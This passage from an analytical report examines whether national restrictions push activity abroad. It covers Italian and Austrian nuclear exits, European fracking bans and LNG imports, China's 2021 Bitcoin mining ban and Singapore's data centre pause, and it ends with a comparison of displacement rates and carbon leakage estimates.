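Enel's history is better evidence that investment moved abroad. At the time of the 1987 vote, Enel already owned a third of Superphénix, a large experimental reactor in France, and its contract kept it in the project. A 2004 law allowed Italian companies to join foreign nuclear ventures again. In 2006 Enel bought 66% of Slovakia's main electricity generator and committed to finishing two reactors at Mochovce, where work had stopped in the early 1990s. It then took control of the Spanish utility Endesa, which owns all or part of most Spanish reactors. It also bought a one-eighth stake in a new French reactor at Flamanville, but withdrew in 2012, after the second referendum had ended its plans to build similar reactors in Italy.

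The Spanish purchase changed the ownership of reactors that were already running, whereas in Slovakia Enel helped to complete new ones at Mochovce, despite Austrian protests. The first of these began supplying electricity in 2023. But Slovakia wanted the reactors finished and might have found another investor. Enel also had other reasons to expand abroad, because Italy had opened its electricity market to competition and forced the company to sell some of its power stations. Enel sold half of its Slovak holding to the Czech group EPH in 2016.

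### Italy's planned return

Giorgia Meloni's government is trying again to bring back nuclear power. Her cabinet approved a bill in October 2025 (World Nuclear News, *Italian bill on nuclear energy progressing through parliament*, 2026). The lower house passed it by 155 votes to 86 on 4 June 2026, and the Senate by 81 to 51 on 23 September (Pagella Politica, *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato*, 2026). The law gives the government 12 months to write detailed rules on building, running and dismantling plants and on managing their waste, but it does not authorise any reactor or choose any site. In September, il Giornale's *Via libera alle nuove centrali. Pichetto* (2026) reported that the rules would follow by December.

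Italy's government prefers small modular reactors, which companies would build largely in factories, to big ones like those at Montalto. Construction is still years away, according to *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (Zampano, 2026). Enel and two Italian engineering companies set up a joint venture in 2025 to study possible designs. Opponents could seek another referendum, as they did in 2011. The government's 2024 energy plan envisages about 8 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, enough to meet roughly 11% of demand, which is less than the share Italy now imports.

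## National fracking bans and imported natural gas

Several European countries ban *hydraulic fracturing*, or fracking, at home but import gas that other countries produce with it. Fracking releases gas from rock, usually shale, that is so dense that the gas cannot flow through it. A company drills down to the rock, turns the drill sideways to follow the layer, and pumps in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure. The pressure cracks the rock, and the sand holds the cracks open so that gas can escape up the well. Shale supplied about 80% of American gas in 2022, according to *Fracking* (2024), a discussion paper from ESYS, the energy project of the German science academies.

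### The restrictions

| Country | Restriction | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | Law of 2011 against fracking | Appears to remain in force |
| Bulgaria | Parliamentary ban of 2012 | Appears to remain in force |
| Germany | Ban on commercial fracking in shale, clay, marl and coal seams, passed in 2016 and in force from 2017 | In force |
| England | Moratorium from 2019, lifted in September 2022 and restored that autumn | In force; a bill to make it permanent is before Parliament |

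The German law allows two exceptions. Companies may still frack sandstone, which they have done about 300 times since the 1960s, and researchers may drill up to four test wells in shale if the state government agrees. Nobody had drilled one by 2024. Parliament was supposed to review the ban in 2021 but had not done so by the end of 2022, according to the federal environment agency's *Fracking zur Schiefergasförderung in Deutschland* (Umweltbundesamt, 2022).

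England permitted fracking for most of the 2010s. Its first fracked shale well, near Blackpool, triggered two small earthquakes in 2011, and the government suspended fracking for about a year. Tremors at a second Lancashire site led to a moratorium in 2019. Liz Truss lifted it during the gas crisis of 2022, and her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored it within weeks. The moratorium is only a policy, so a minister can reverse it. On 4 November 2026 the government introduced a bill that would block fracking permanently, according to *Energy Independence Bill* (Holder, 2026). *Ban on low volume fracking looks unlikely* (Drill or Drop, 2025) reported that fracking with small volumes of fluid falls outside the moratorium, and that a minister would promise only to keep the definition under review.

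### What Europe imports

Russia was the EU's largest gas supplier until it cut deliveries after invading Ukraine in 2022. Council of the EU's *Where does the EU's gas come from?* gives these import figures in billion cubic metres (bcm):

| Supplier | 2021 | 2025 | Share of 2025 imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 79.5 | 89.3 | 30.9% |
| United States | 18.9 | 75.6 | 26.2% |
| Russia | Over 150 | 36.0 | 12.5% |

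Russian gas deliveries fell by at least 114 bcm a year, and American deliveries replaced about half of that. European gas demand also fell by 19% between 2021 and 2024.

American gas crosses the Atlantic as *liquefied natural gas* (LNG), cooled to about −160°C so that it fits into tankers. The EU imported a record 146 bcm of LNG in 2025, 58% of it from the United States, according to *EU LNG imports hit record high in 2025* (2026), a report from ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. (The Council's figure for American gas implies about 52%, apparently because the Council uses different data.) If American exports contain the same share of shale gas as American production, between 40% and 50% of the EU's LNG is fracked American gas.

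The dependence has continued in 2026. The volume of the EU's LNG imports in the first quarter was 2.9% above the 2025 monthly average, according to OGN's *EU energy imports remain stable in Q1 2026 as LNG volumes rise*. Imports dipped slightly between March and May, during a war in the Middle East that threatened shipments from Qatar. The EU plans to ban all Russian gas imports by the end of 2027, which will probably increase its need for LNG.

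Britain relies less on gas shipped by tanker. In 2024, pipelines from Norway supplied 46% of its gas, its own fields 39% and liquefied natural gas (LNG) 15%, based on the North Sea Transition Authority's *2024 Emissions intensity of producing natural gas* (2025). About two-thirds of the LNG came from the United States.

### Poland as a control case

If the bans caused the dependence on imports, European countries that allowed fracking should have produced shale gas. Poland is the best test because it wanted to replace Russian gas, offered licences from the mid-2000s and attracted ExxonMobil, Chevron and Total. In 2010 its foreign minister predicted that the country would become a second Norway.

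The early estimates seemed to justify this:

| Estimate | Recoverable shale gas in Poland (bcm) |
|---|---|
| Advanced Resources International (ARI), for the US government, 2011 | 5,295 |
| Polish Geological Institute, March 2012 | 346–768 |
| US Geological Survey, July 2012 | 38 (range 0–116) |
| ARI, for the US government, 2013 | About 4,130 |

ARI's first figure equalled 325 years of Polish consumption. The estimates differed so much because geologists had few measurements from the shale itself and had to assume how much of it was suitable and how much each well would yield. In *Potential for Technically Recoverable Unconventional Gas and Oil Resources* (Gautier, Pitman and colleagues, 2012), the US Geological Survey assumed about half the yield per well and a third of the area that the Polish institute did.

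Drilling in Poland supported the pessimists. According to Scientific American's *Can Fracking Power Europe?*, companies had drilled 72 wells by the end of 2015 and successfully fracked 25 of them. Gas flowed at a tenth to a third of the rate needed to make a profit, and no well entered commercial production. Polish shale lies 3 to 5 km down, compared with 1 to 2 km in most successful American areas, and some of it contains so much clay that it fractures poorly. The last large foreign company left in June 2015. Companies also gave up in Romania, Lithuania and Denmark, usually because of poor results. They do not seem to have returned even when gas prices reached a record in 2022.

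Allowing fracking was not enough to create a shale gas industry in Poland, but the Polish results cannot show what lies under other countries. Companies may need 50 to 100 wells to judge a single shale formation, and Poland's 25 fracked wells were spread over several. ARI estimated that France had nearly as much shale gas as Poland. France banned fracking before anyone could test that estimate, so its resources could be as disappointing as Poland's or considerably better.

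British estimates fell too, though part of the apparent fall comes from confusing the gas in the rock with the gas that a company could extract. The British Geological Survey estimated that three areas held about 39,900 bcm of gas, but did not estimate how much was recoverable. ARI estimated that 728 bcm was recoverable, about a decade of British consumption. Colin Snape of the University of Nottingham and colleagues later heated samples of shale from northern England under pressure and obtained very little gas. Their results suggest that the main formation could supply Britain for less than ten years. The British Geological Survey cautioned in *Shale gas resource estimate generates debate in scientific journal Nature Communications* (2019) that the samples were few and came from only two places.

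Britain's lack of production before 2019 is weaker evidence of poor geology than Poland's failure, because Britain restricted drilling. Lancashire's council refused the company Cuadrilla permission to drill in 2015, and the limit on tremors was so strict that it effectively ruled out fracking, according to The Conversation's *Fracking in the UK was doomed a decade ago*. The article also says that only about a quarter of the country's shale area is accessible, because the rest is built up or otherwise off limits.

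### What German or British wells could have replaced

Experts consulted by ESYS thought that Germany could produce 5 to 10 bcm of shale gas a year from 400 to 800 wells. The industry association BVEG (2026) reports that domestic output of 4.25 bcm covered 4.8% of German demand in 2025, which implies total demand of about 89 bcm. Shale gas could therefore have met 6% to 11% of demand. It would have replaced 4% to 9% of the Russian gas that Europe lost, or 7% to 13% of the gas that the EU now buys from the United States.

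If Britain had also produced 5 to 10 bcm a year, which is optimistic given the laboratory results, this would have equalled at least half of its 2024 LNG imports of about 10 bcm. But even if both countries had produced 10 bcm each, the total would have been less than a fifth of what Russia stopped delivering.

*Study Sees Significant Potential in Fracking Gas* (Drewnitzky, 2026) reports a higher estimate of Germany's potential output, 20 bcm a year. The estimate comes from Hans-Joachim Kümpel, a former head of the federal geological institute, in a study for the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to Germany's pro-market liberal party. At ESYS's output per well, producing that much gas would take about 1,600 wells in a densely populated country with no commercial shale industry.

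Companies might not have drilled even without a ban. ESYS cites production costs of €26 to €43 per megawatt-hour, before transport and profit, compared with forecast gas prices of €18 to €59 for 2030. Industry representatives expected production to start five to nine years after an application, so lifting the ban in 2022 could not have helped that winter. For gas to flow by 2022, companies would have had to apply between about 2013 and 2017, when Russian gas was cheap.

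The closure of the Dutch Groningen field probably removed far more gas from European supply than the fracking bans did. The Dutch government closed this huge conventional field because extraction caused earthquakes that damaged thousands of homes. The field produced 54 billion cubic metres in 2013 and stopped regular production in 2023. Its closure, the decline of older North Sea fields, and the nuclear closures that slightly raised German gas use together left Europe more exposed when Russia cut supplies. The fracking bans may have made Europe's dependence on imported gas somewhat worse, most plausibly in Britain or France, but they did not create it.

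The displacement rate may also be below 100%. In 2022 the world's LNG terminals were running close to capacity, so more demand could hardly raise production that year, and European buyers mostly outbid poorer countries such as Pakistan for existing cargoes. Over a decade, exporters can build terminals and drill more wells. ESYS expects that German shale gas would add to the world's supply rather than replace imports, which implies a displacement rate near zero. This is probably too low for the long run, because exporters would have less reason to expand if Europe needed less LNG. The rate should still be below 100%, since scarcer gas costs more and some customers would use less of it.

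### Emissions from liquefied gas

LNG takes energy to cool, ship and turn back into gas, and methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, leaks along the way. The North Sea Transition Authority, the British regulator, compares emissions per *barrel of oil equivalent*, the amount of gas with as much energy as a barrel of oil. Its figures exclude burning the gas, which adds roughly 310 kg whatever the source. In kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent for 2024:

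| Source of British gas | Production and delivery | Including burning |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian pipeline | 8 | About 318 |
| British fields | 28 | About 338 |
| LNG, average | 85 | About 395 |

American LNG matched the average, and Qatar's was slightly lower, at 77. Politicians have cited an earlier version of the comparison to argue that British gas is four times cleaner than LNG. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025) called this highly misleading, because British gas emits only about 15% less when the emissions from burning it are included. The gap may be even smaller if, as Green Alliance's *The climate blind spot* (2026) argues, British fields leak more methane than is officially reported.

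These numbers allow a rough test of whether a ban helps the climate. If shale gas would have been as clean to produce as North Sea gas, each barrel left in the ground saves 338 kg of emissions, and each barrel of LNG that replaces it adds 395 kg. The ban then lowers worldwide emissions if the displacement rate is below 338 ÷ 395, or about 86%. The threshold is lower if some customers who go without gas burn coal instead.

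Based on the British figures, replacing 20 bcm of German gas with LNG would add about 7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Kümpel estimates that German fracking could save up to 18 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, depending on where the LNG comes from. Both calculations assume that German gas would replace LNG one for one.

*The greenhouse gas footprint of liquefied natural gas (LNG)* (Howarth, 2024) gives a much higher estimate of LNG's emissions. Robert Howarth, an ecologist at Cornell University, calculated that American LNG causes emissions of 160 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule, 33% more than coal's 120. The result depends partly on the period considered. Methane traps a lot of heat but breaks down within decades, so a tonne of it counts as more than 80 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years and about 30 over a century. Howarth's main figures use 20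 years, while the British regulator uses 100. Over a century, he finds LNG about as bad as coal or worse.

Critics also dispute how much methane Howarth assumes American wells and pipelines leak. CleanTechnica's *Criticisms Of LNG Export Emissions Study Don't Withstand Scrutiny* (2024), which defends him, describes the paper's unusually public and bitter peer review. Howarth also compares the fuels by the heat they contain, but a modern gas plant turns about 55% of that heat into electricity and a coal plant about 40%. On his own 20-year figures, LNG and coal would then emit nearly the same amount per megajoule of electricity, about 290 grams for LNG and 300 for coal.

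For fracking bans, comparing LNG with domestic shale gas, which also leaks methane, matters more than comparing it with coal. The experts who advise the German parliament on fracking expected 2% to 4% of German shale gas to escape, while a report they had commissioned estimated well below 1%. If the higher estimate is right, domestic gas loses much of its climate advantage over LNG.

The EU can influence emissions abroad through its import rules. From 2027, importers must show that foreign producers monitor methane to a standard equivalent to the EU's, and binding limits on methane are due in 2030, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Fracking remains a taboo in Germany* (2026).

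### Harms near the wells

Most objections to fracking in Europe concerned local harms: earthquakes, lorry traffic, noise, air pollution and spills of contaminated water. A ban prevents these harms at home even if gas production moves abroad. The benefit is probably modest where regulation is strict. ESYS judged the risks of earthquakes and groundwater pollution in Germany to be low. It knew of only one fatal earthquake linked to fracking, which killed two people in China in 2019.

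People who live near wells in Texas, Pennsylvania or Louisiana bear these harms from producing the gas that Europe imports. ESYS cites a Harvard study in which people living near or downwind of American wells had a 2.5% higher risk of death, but ESYS considers the health evidence insufficient to establish cause. A single well can require 19,000 cubic metres of water. Some of the water comes back up contaminated, and American companies inject most of this into deep wells, a practice that German law largely forbids. However, a well in a sparsely populated part of Texas disturbs fewer people than one in Lancashire or Lower Saxony.

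Germany's state-owned gas company SEFE has agreed to buy 2 million tonnes of LNG a year from Argentina for eight years, starting in late 2027, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Argentina's first long-term LNG export contract* (2026). That is about 2.7 bcm a year, roughly half the low estimate of what German shale could produce. Most of it will come from Vaca Muerta, a shale formation in Patagonia where companies routinely frack. Argentina was already developing Vaca Muerta for its own use, but the contract takes up more than 80% of the first export vessel's capacity, so Germany is helping to pay for the expansion, in addition to buying gas from existing American producers.

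## China's ban on cryptocurrency mining and Singapore's pause on data centres

A company can unplug its computers, ship them abroad and switch them on again within weeks, which it can't do with a gas well or a reactor. China hosted nearly half of the world's Bitcoin mining when it banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021. Worldwide Bitcoin mining recovered in about six months. Singapore stopped accepting new data centres, the buildings in which companies run large numbers of computers, in 2019. Its existing data centres stayed open, but companies built some new ones across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor.

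### The Chinese measures

In Bitcoin mining, computers race to guess a number that lets them add the next batch of transactions to a public record, and the winner receives new bitcoins and fees. The software adjusts the difficulty so that someone wins about every ten minutes, however many machines compete. In May 2021 about 2.9 million specialised machines were mining Bitcoin and used some 13 gigawatts of electricity, according to *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* (de Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues, 2022).

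In March 2021, Inner Mongolia, a coal-rich region that had missed its 2020 energy target, announced that it would phase out cryptocurrency mining, Dialogue Earth reported. On 21 May, a committee of China's cabinet called for action against Bitcoin mining and trading. Gov.cn's *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021) lists this among measures to protect the financial system. Over the next four weeks, the four provinces with about 90% of Chinese mining (Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Yunnan and Sichuan) either ordered miners to stop or cut off their power. In September, the national government prohibited new mining projects and told power companies not to supply miners. It cited mining's energy use, carbon emissions and small contribution to the economy, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021).

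### Where the machines went

Most miners join pools, which combine their computing power and share the rewards. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at the University of Cambridge, estimates where mining takes place from the internet addresses that several large pools record. Its figures for each country's share of the world's Bitcoin computing power come from Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022):

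| | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

China's share of global cryptocurrency mining had already fallen by almost 30 percentage points before the crackdown. The computing power used for mining in the United States also grew by two-thirds between January and June 2021, so some of the later American growth would probably have happened anyway.

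Worldwide mining power fell by 38% in June 2021, reaching a low of 57 exahashes per second (quintillions of guesses per second) on 27 June. By 21 December it was 194, almost its earlier level, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248. Daily figures are noisy because analysts infer them from how quickly miners find winning numbers, which depends partly on luck.

Kazakhstan attracted miners because it was close and its electricity cost about half as much as the average in China, Russia or the United States, according to the Eurasian Research Institute. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) reports that the head of one Kazakh company, which had just built a 180-megawatt site, received dozens of calls a day from Chinese miners looking for space. But Kazakhstan's miners had 18% of a network that used 13 gigawatts, so they would have needed about 2.4 gigawatts,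 more than a tenth of the country's 22 gigawatts of generating capacity. Power cuts followed, and the government raised taxes on miners and pursued unregistered ones. Kazakhstan's mining peaked in October 2021, four months after the Chinese provinces acted.

The United States had more room for mining. In *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*, George, Han and Salvo (2026) found from customs records that American imports of mining machines rose by 58% relative to similar electronics after the ban. The machines went mainly to states that already had large mining sites, such as Texas and Georgia. The increase peaked several months after the ban and included machines from countries other than China, so Americans were probably buying new machines as well as taking in idle Chinese ones.

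Before the ban, many Chinese miners already moved their machines to Sichuan each rainy season for cheap hydropower, then returned to coal power in Xinjiang when the rivers fell. Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61% during the 2020 rainy season.

### A rough displacement rate

*The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* explains why mining should recover after a ban. The network pays out about the same number of bitcoins however many machines take part. When the Chinese machines stopped, each foreign machine earned more bitcoins, so it became profitable to add more machines. If the price of bitcoin and the cost of mining stay the same, miners abroad keep adding machines until the world total returns to its old level, which is a displacement rate of 100%.

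The actual recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because the price of bitcoin reached a record in November 2021 and would have attracted more miners even without a ban. Electricity may also cost more in the new locations, and since miners cannot operate at a loss for long, the same rewards would then support less mining.

George and colleagues measured electricity directly. Using difference-in-differences, they compared the main mining provinces and states with others in China and the United States until July 2023:

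| Change per month (GWh) | Four Chinese provinces | Five US states | Share offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | −6,768 | +2,095 | 31% |
| Fossil-fuel generation | −5,684 | +2,130 | 37% |

The estimated fall in China's electricity use seems too large. It equals about 9 gigawatts of constant demand, or some 70% of what the whole Bitcoin network was using in May 2021, when China had about 44% of the network. Some Chinese miners produced other cryptocurrencies, but probably not enough to explain the gap. When the economists analysed China separately, they found a more plausible fall of 4,679 GWh a month, or 6.4 gigawatts. With that figure, the American increase offsets 44% of the Chinese fall.

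Both percentages leave out mining that moved to Kazakhstan, Canada and elsewhere. The study found no significant rise in electricity use in the other main mining countries, but its comparison of whole countries was crude and could have missed an increase.

The best rough estimate of the displacement rate for computing power is close to 100% within a year. This is based on the fixed mining reward and the quick recovery of the world total, and nobody has compared it with a full account of what would have happened without the ban. The displacement rate for electricity was probably at least 31% to 44%, because that share went to the United States alone.

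### Did the move make mining dirtier?

De Vries and colleagues combined the Cambridge data on mining locations with the average carbon emissions of each area's electricity. They estimated that mining emitted 478 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 558 grams in August 2021, an increase of 17%. The renewable share of the electricity miners used fell from 42% to 25%. Miners had lost access to hydropower in Sichuan and Yunnan, and many of those who moved to Kazakhstan relied on inefficient coal plants.

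One month may not be representative, especially when Kazakhstan's share was near its peak. *A deep dive into Bitcoin's environmental impact* (Neumueller, 2022) reports that the Cambridge centre's own estimate rose by only 8%, from 491 grams in 2020 to 532 in 2021. By January 2022 it had fallen to 507, 3% above the 2020 average. The investment company CoinShares argued that the ban mainly reduced the seasonal swings in emissions, according to *Bitcoin's Carbon Footprint Revisited* (2023).

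The location data are also imperfect, because the pools covered only 44% of the network and miners can hide their location by routing their connection through another country. Germany and Ireland appeared to host about 9% of mining in August 2021, although neither is known to have large mining sites. Leaving out both countries raises the August figure to 574 grams, so hidden locations may have made the increase look too small.

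Using average emissions is a more serious problem. When miners in Yunnan use hydropower, less of it is left for everyone else, and coal plants may have to make up the shortfall. George and colleagues found that fossil-fuel generation fell after the ban even in Yunnan, where more than 80% of electricity is renewable. If so, Chinese mining was always dirtier than the averages suggest, and the move changed emissions less than they imply. In the United States, old coal plants supplied much of the extra electricity.

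The ban therefore probably raised emissions per unit of electricity somewhat, but the evidence does not show that it raised total emissions. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* describes an earlier forecast by Sang and colleagues, in which the effect of a Chinese ban depended on where miners moved. Mining's global emissions would fall by 0.2% if miners spread out in proportion to existing mining elsewhere, but rise by 4.4% if they went wherever mining was most profitable.

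### Covert mining in China

China's reported share jumped from zero in August 2021 to 22% in September, too fast for miners to have built that many hidden sites in between. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks some miners had never stopped, and had disguised themselves as foreign until they felt confident enough to use Chinese connections. But the world total, which does not depend on internet addresses, had fallen by about as much as China's entire share, so most Chinese machines must have stopped in June. Some probably restarted over the summer, in which case the August figures overstate how much mining had moved abroad.

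Mining in China has since grown again, although the ban remains in force. In late 2025 the country had 14.1% of the world's Bitcoin computing power, behind the United States (37.8%) and Russia (15.5%), according to Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025). China's computing power, at 145 exahashes per second, was about twice its level before the ban, though newer machines make far more guesses per unit of electricity. A Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025) attributes the return to higher bitcoin prices, surplus electricity in Xinjiang and local governments that had built too many data centres. Canaan, a maker of mining machines, earned 30% of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 3% in 2022.

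Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, describes investment moving from Bitcoin mining to AI and weaker mining machines shutting down. These machines cannot run AI because their chips do only one kind of calculation.

Owners of general-purpose chips can switch them to other work without moving them. In September 2022 Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, switched to a system that needs no mining. Its miners had mostly used graphics processors, which can also mine other currencies. George and colleagues estimate that about 30% of Ethereum's computing power moved to other currencies almost immediately, though comparisons between currencies are rough.

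### Singapore's pause and reopening

Singapore paused approvals for new data centres in 2019, mainly by withholding state land. The country is small, had promised to limit its carbon emissions, and generates about 95% of its electricity from natural gas, almost all of it imported. Data centres used about 7% of its electricity in 2020. Existing sites kept running during the pause, and companies could finish projects that already had approval.

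The government ended the pause in 2022 but continued to ration new capacity. Companies competed for it by showing that they would use energy efficiently and benefit the economy. A new data centre could use no more than 0.3 units of electricity for cooling and other purposes for every unit its computers used. In July 2023 the government awarded about 80 megawatts to four applicants: Microsoft, the American operator Equinix, the Chinese operator GDS, and a partnership between AirTrunk and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

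In 2024 Singapore had over 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity. A plan published that year promised at least 300 megawatts more, and another 200 or more for operators that used green energy. In December 2025 the government invited bids for at least 200 megawatts.

### Johor

Johor lies across a narrow strait from Singapore, close enough for data to travel between them in a few thousandths of a second. It has about 25 times as much land, and its land and electricity are cheaper. In 2021 it had roughly 10 megawatts of data centre capacity. By mid-2024 the research firm DC Byte counted about 1.6 gigawatts, including sites that were under construction or only planned. Several hundred megawatts were operating by 2025, and the planned total had grown to several gigawatts.

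The pause contributed to Johor's growth. GDS chose Johor during the pause and presented its campus there as a way to serve Singapore's customers. But most of Johor's growth came after 2022, when demand for AI was rising quickly. Data centres also multiplied around Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta, which suggests that much of the investment would have come to the region without the pause.

Singapore's earlier growth allows a rough estimate of how much data-centre capacity its restrictions prevented. Before the pause, it approved about 770 megawatts on state industrial land over roughly five years, or 150 megawatts a year. At that rate, the three-year pause prevented about 450 megawatts. Including rationing brings the total by the end of 2025 to around 900 or 1,000 megawatts. If all of this had gone to Johor, it could account for everything operating there in 2025, but only a minority of what companies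 planned to build.

This calculation could be too low, because Singapore might have approved more once AI demand took off, or too high, because some projects went to Indonesia or elsewhere. Nobody appears to have estimated a displacement rate. The rate was probably high for projects Singapore turned away during the pause, since their customers still needed the computing and had several alternatives nearby.

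Even a moderate displacement rate could have raised carbon emissions. Power generation in Peninsular Malaysia, much of it from coal, emits roughly 0.75 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 0.4 kg in Singapore. At those averages, global emissions rise if more than about 53% of the electricity use moves to Johor. Singapore still conserves its own land and electricity, which was among its main reasons for the pause.

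Data centres moved more slowly than Bitcoin miners. Data centres in Johor took about four years to reach several hundred megawatts, while Bitcoin miners replaced several gigawatts in six months. Miners can work from shipping containers beside a power station, whereas most data centres need elaborate cooling, fast network connections and a reliable grid. Mining machines also crossed borders freely, unlike the most advanced AI chips, which are subject to American export controls. But once a data centre is running abroad, companies can send work to it over a network without moving any hardware.

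Johor has since become more selective. In 2024 the state set up a committee to vet data centres. The committee rejected nearly 30% of applications in its first months, mainly to protect water and electricity supplies. Malaysia raised electricity prices for the largest users in July 2025. That November, Johor said it would no longer approve data centres in the two lowest reliability classes, Tier 1 and Tier 2, because they used too much water. Large operators usually build to higher standards, so the rule probably affects few of the biggest projects.

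## What decided whether the activity moved

Almost all of China's Bitcoin mining capacity reappeared abroad, while none of the work on America's supersonic airliner did. The other cases fall between these two or are too poorly measured to place.

| Restriction | What moved abroad | What did not | Best estimate of displacement | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stem cell funding limits, 2001–2009 | Some work on deriving new lines | Most scientists and most other research | No rate; US output 35–40% below expectation relative to foreign output, then a recovery | Moderate for the US setback, weak for a rise abroad |
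| German genetic engineering rules, 1980s | Some new company laboratories | Existing laboratories, insulin production | Unknown | Weak |
| EU restrictions on GM crops, from 1998 | Some company research | Most of the lost field trials | Unknown; probably well below 100% for trials | Moderate for trials, weak for research |
| US supersonic airliner, cancelled in 1971 | Nothing identifiable | The project, which ended | About zero | Fairly strong |
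| German nuclear closures, 2011–2017 | About a fifth of the replacement electricity | Nuclear generation | Well below 19% for nuclear power | Strong |
| Austrian and Italian nuclear exits | Some investment by Enel | Nearly all reactor construction | Near zero for Austria, somewhat higher for Italy | Moderate |
| European fracking bans | Possibly some gas production | Drilling that would not have paid | Probably below 100% | Weak |
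| China's ban on cryptocurrency mining, 2021 | Most Bitcoin computing power | Covert mining | Near 100% for computing power, at least 31–44% for electricity | Strong for the recovery, rough for the rate |
| Singapore's data centre pause, 2019–2022 | Some new data centres | Existing data centres | Unknown; probably high for rejected projects | Weak |

Nine restrictions are too few to measure the influence of seven possible explanations, but they can show which explanations fail on their own.

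### Mobility and trade

Bitcoin mining fits the idea that mobile activities leave, since its machines can run in a shipping container beside any power station. American stem cell scientists are a counterexample, because few left even though they could have emigrated and some had offers.

The outcome also depends on whether new investment can move, even if existing plants cannot. Singapore's data centres stayed where they were while new ones were built in Johor. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), a review of research on carbon markets like the EU's, cites European studies in which companies shifted more investment abroad in industries that need little heavy equipment. Cement and steel plants are harder to move. According to ProMarket's *Concerns About Green Regulation Pushing Industry to Pollution Havens May Be Overstated* (2026), such industries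 may instead cut output or delay investment at home while customers import more. Production can therefore move abroad even if no company relocates.

Singapore's data centres also fit the idea that displacement depends on whether customers can import the product, because a company in Singapore can use computers in Johor over a cable. German electricity fits badly, because Germany had power lines to most of its neighbours, yet its own coal and gas plants replaced about four-fifths of the lost nuclear output. By contrast, Chen and colleagues report that when a group of north-eastern American states put a price on power plants' carbon emissions, buyers there turned to gas plants in neighbouring states. The carbon price made every fossil-fuel plant in those states more expensive to run, whereas Germany had closed only reactors and still had spare coal plants.

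### Markets, money and profit

A country influences foreign producers mainly through what it buys, so a large market can discourage production abroad. Monsanto shelved its GM wheat partly because buyers in Europe and Japan would have refused it. China's ban on Bitcoin mining didn't discourage mining elsewhere, even though China had nearly half of the world's mining. China mattered as a producer, and the network paid the same rewards to whoever replaced its miners.

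Statistical evidence on carbon emissions also suggests that less activity moves abroad when the restricting economy is larger. In *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu (2025) found significantly higher leakage rates in small open economies. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, the predicted leakage rate fell by almost five percentage points for every additional 10% of world emissions that a policy covered. In one of these models, leakage through lost competitiveness was 28% if the EU acted alone and 3% if China joined it.

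When a government withdraws money, other funders can keep the work at home, as donors and state governments did for American stem cell research. Funding does not explain why German drug companies built some of their laboratories in the United States, because they had lost no funding and could pay for laboratories anywhere. A project that lacks money also does not necessarily move abroad. After Congress stopped funding the Boeing 2707, no bank would finance it and no foreign government took it over.

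Poor economics better explains the failure of the Boeing 2707, since supersonic airliners lost money for the governments that did build them. Poland's shale gas failed for a similar reason, although Poland allowed fracking. Germany's reactors are the exception because they were cheap to run, but foreign reactors had little spare capacity to replace their output. A profitable activity moves only if producers abroad have room to expand.

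### Foreign dependence and time

A restriction could also reduce activity abroad if foreign work depends on the restricting country's knowledge or on competition with it. Supersonic airliners only partly fit this idea. The end of the American project gave airlines less reason to buy Concorde, but the British and French governments kept paying for it.

Evidence on the spread of knowledge is also limited. The after-the-fact studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed do not measure whether carbon markets spread cleaner technology to other countries. The closest evidence comes from Japan, where companies covered by the Tokyo and Saitama carbon markets also cut emissions at their plants elsewhere. These plants belonged to the same companies, so the result is weak evidence of whether foreign competitors would have learned anything.

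A long restriction gives companies more time to leave and makes a recovery harder. European GM crop research fits this, because few of the companies that gave it up have returned. Austria's ban on nuclear power does not, because it has caused little or no displacement since 1978, whereas Bitcoin mining recovered abroad in six months. Expectations may matter more than how long a rule has been in force, because BASF's move and the setback in American stem cell research both began before the rules were in place.

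Two conditions together explain the cases better than any single factor. Somebody must still want to pay for the activity, and a producer abroad must be able to supply it on better terms than anyone left at home. Bitcoin mining met both conditions. German electricity met the first but usually not the second, because German coal plants could supply it. Supersonic airliners failed the first, because hardly anyone wanted them at their real cost. In research, the funder takes the place of the customer, which is why American stem cell research mostly stayed.

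### Measured carbon leakage

In 25 modelling studies of carbon markets, Chen and colleagues found leakage rates between −8% and 90%, with an average of 27%. Measurements based on what happened after governments acted tend to be lower. Hemmerlé and colleagues estimated rates for 14 manufacturing industries in 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. The median was about 3%, but a minority of industries with high rates, such as basic metals in some countries, raised the average to 14%. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade*, another OECD working paper, estimates that leakage through trade offset about 13% of the emission cuts in cement and steel.

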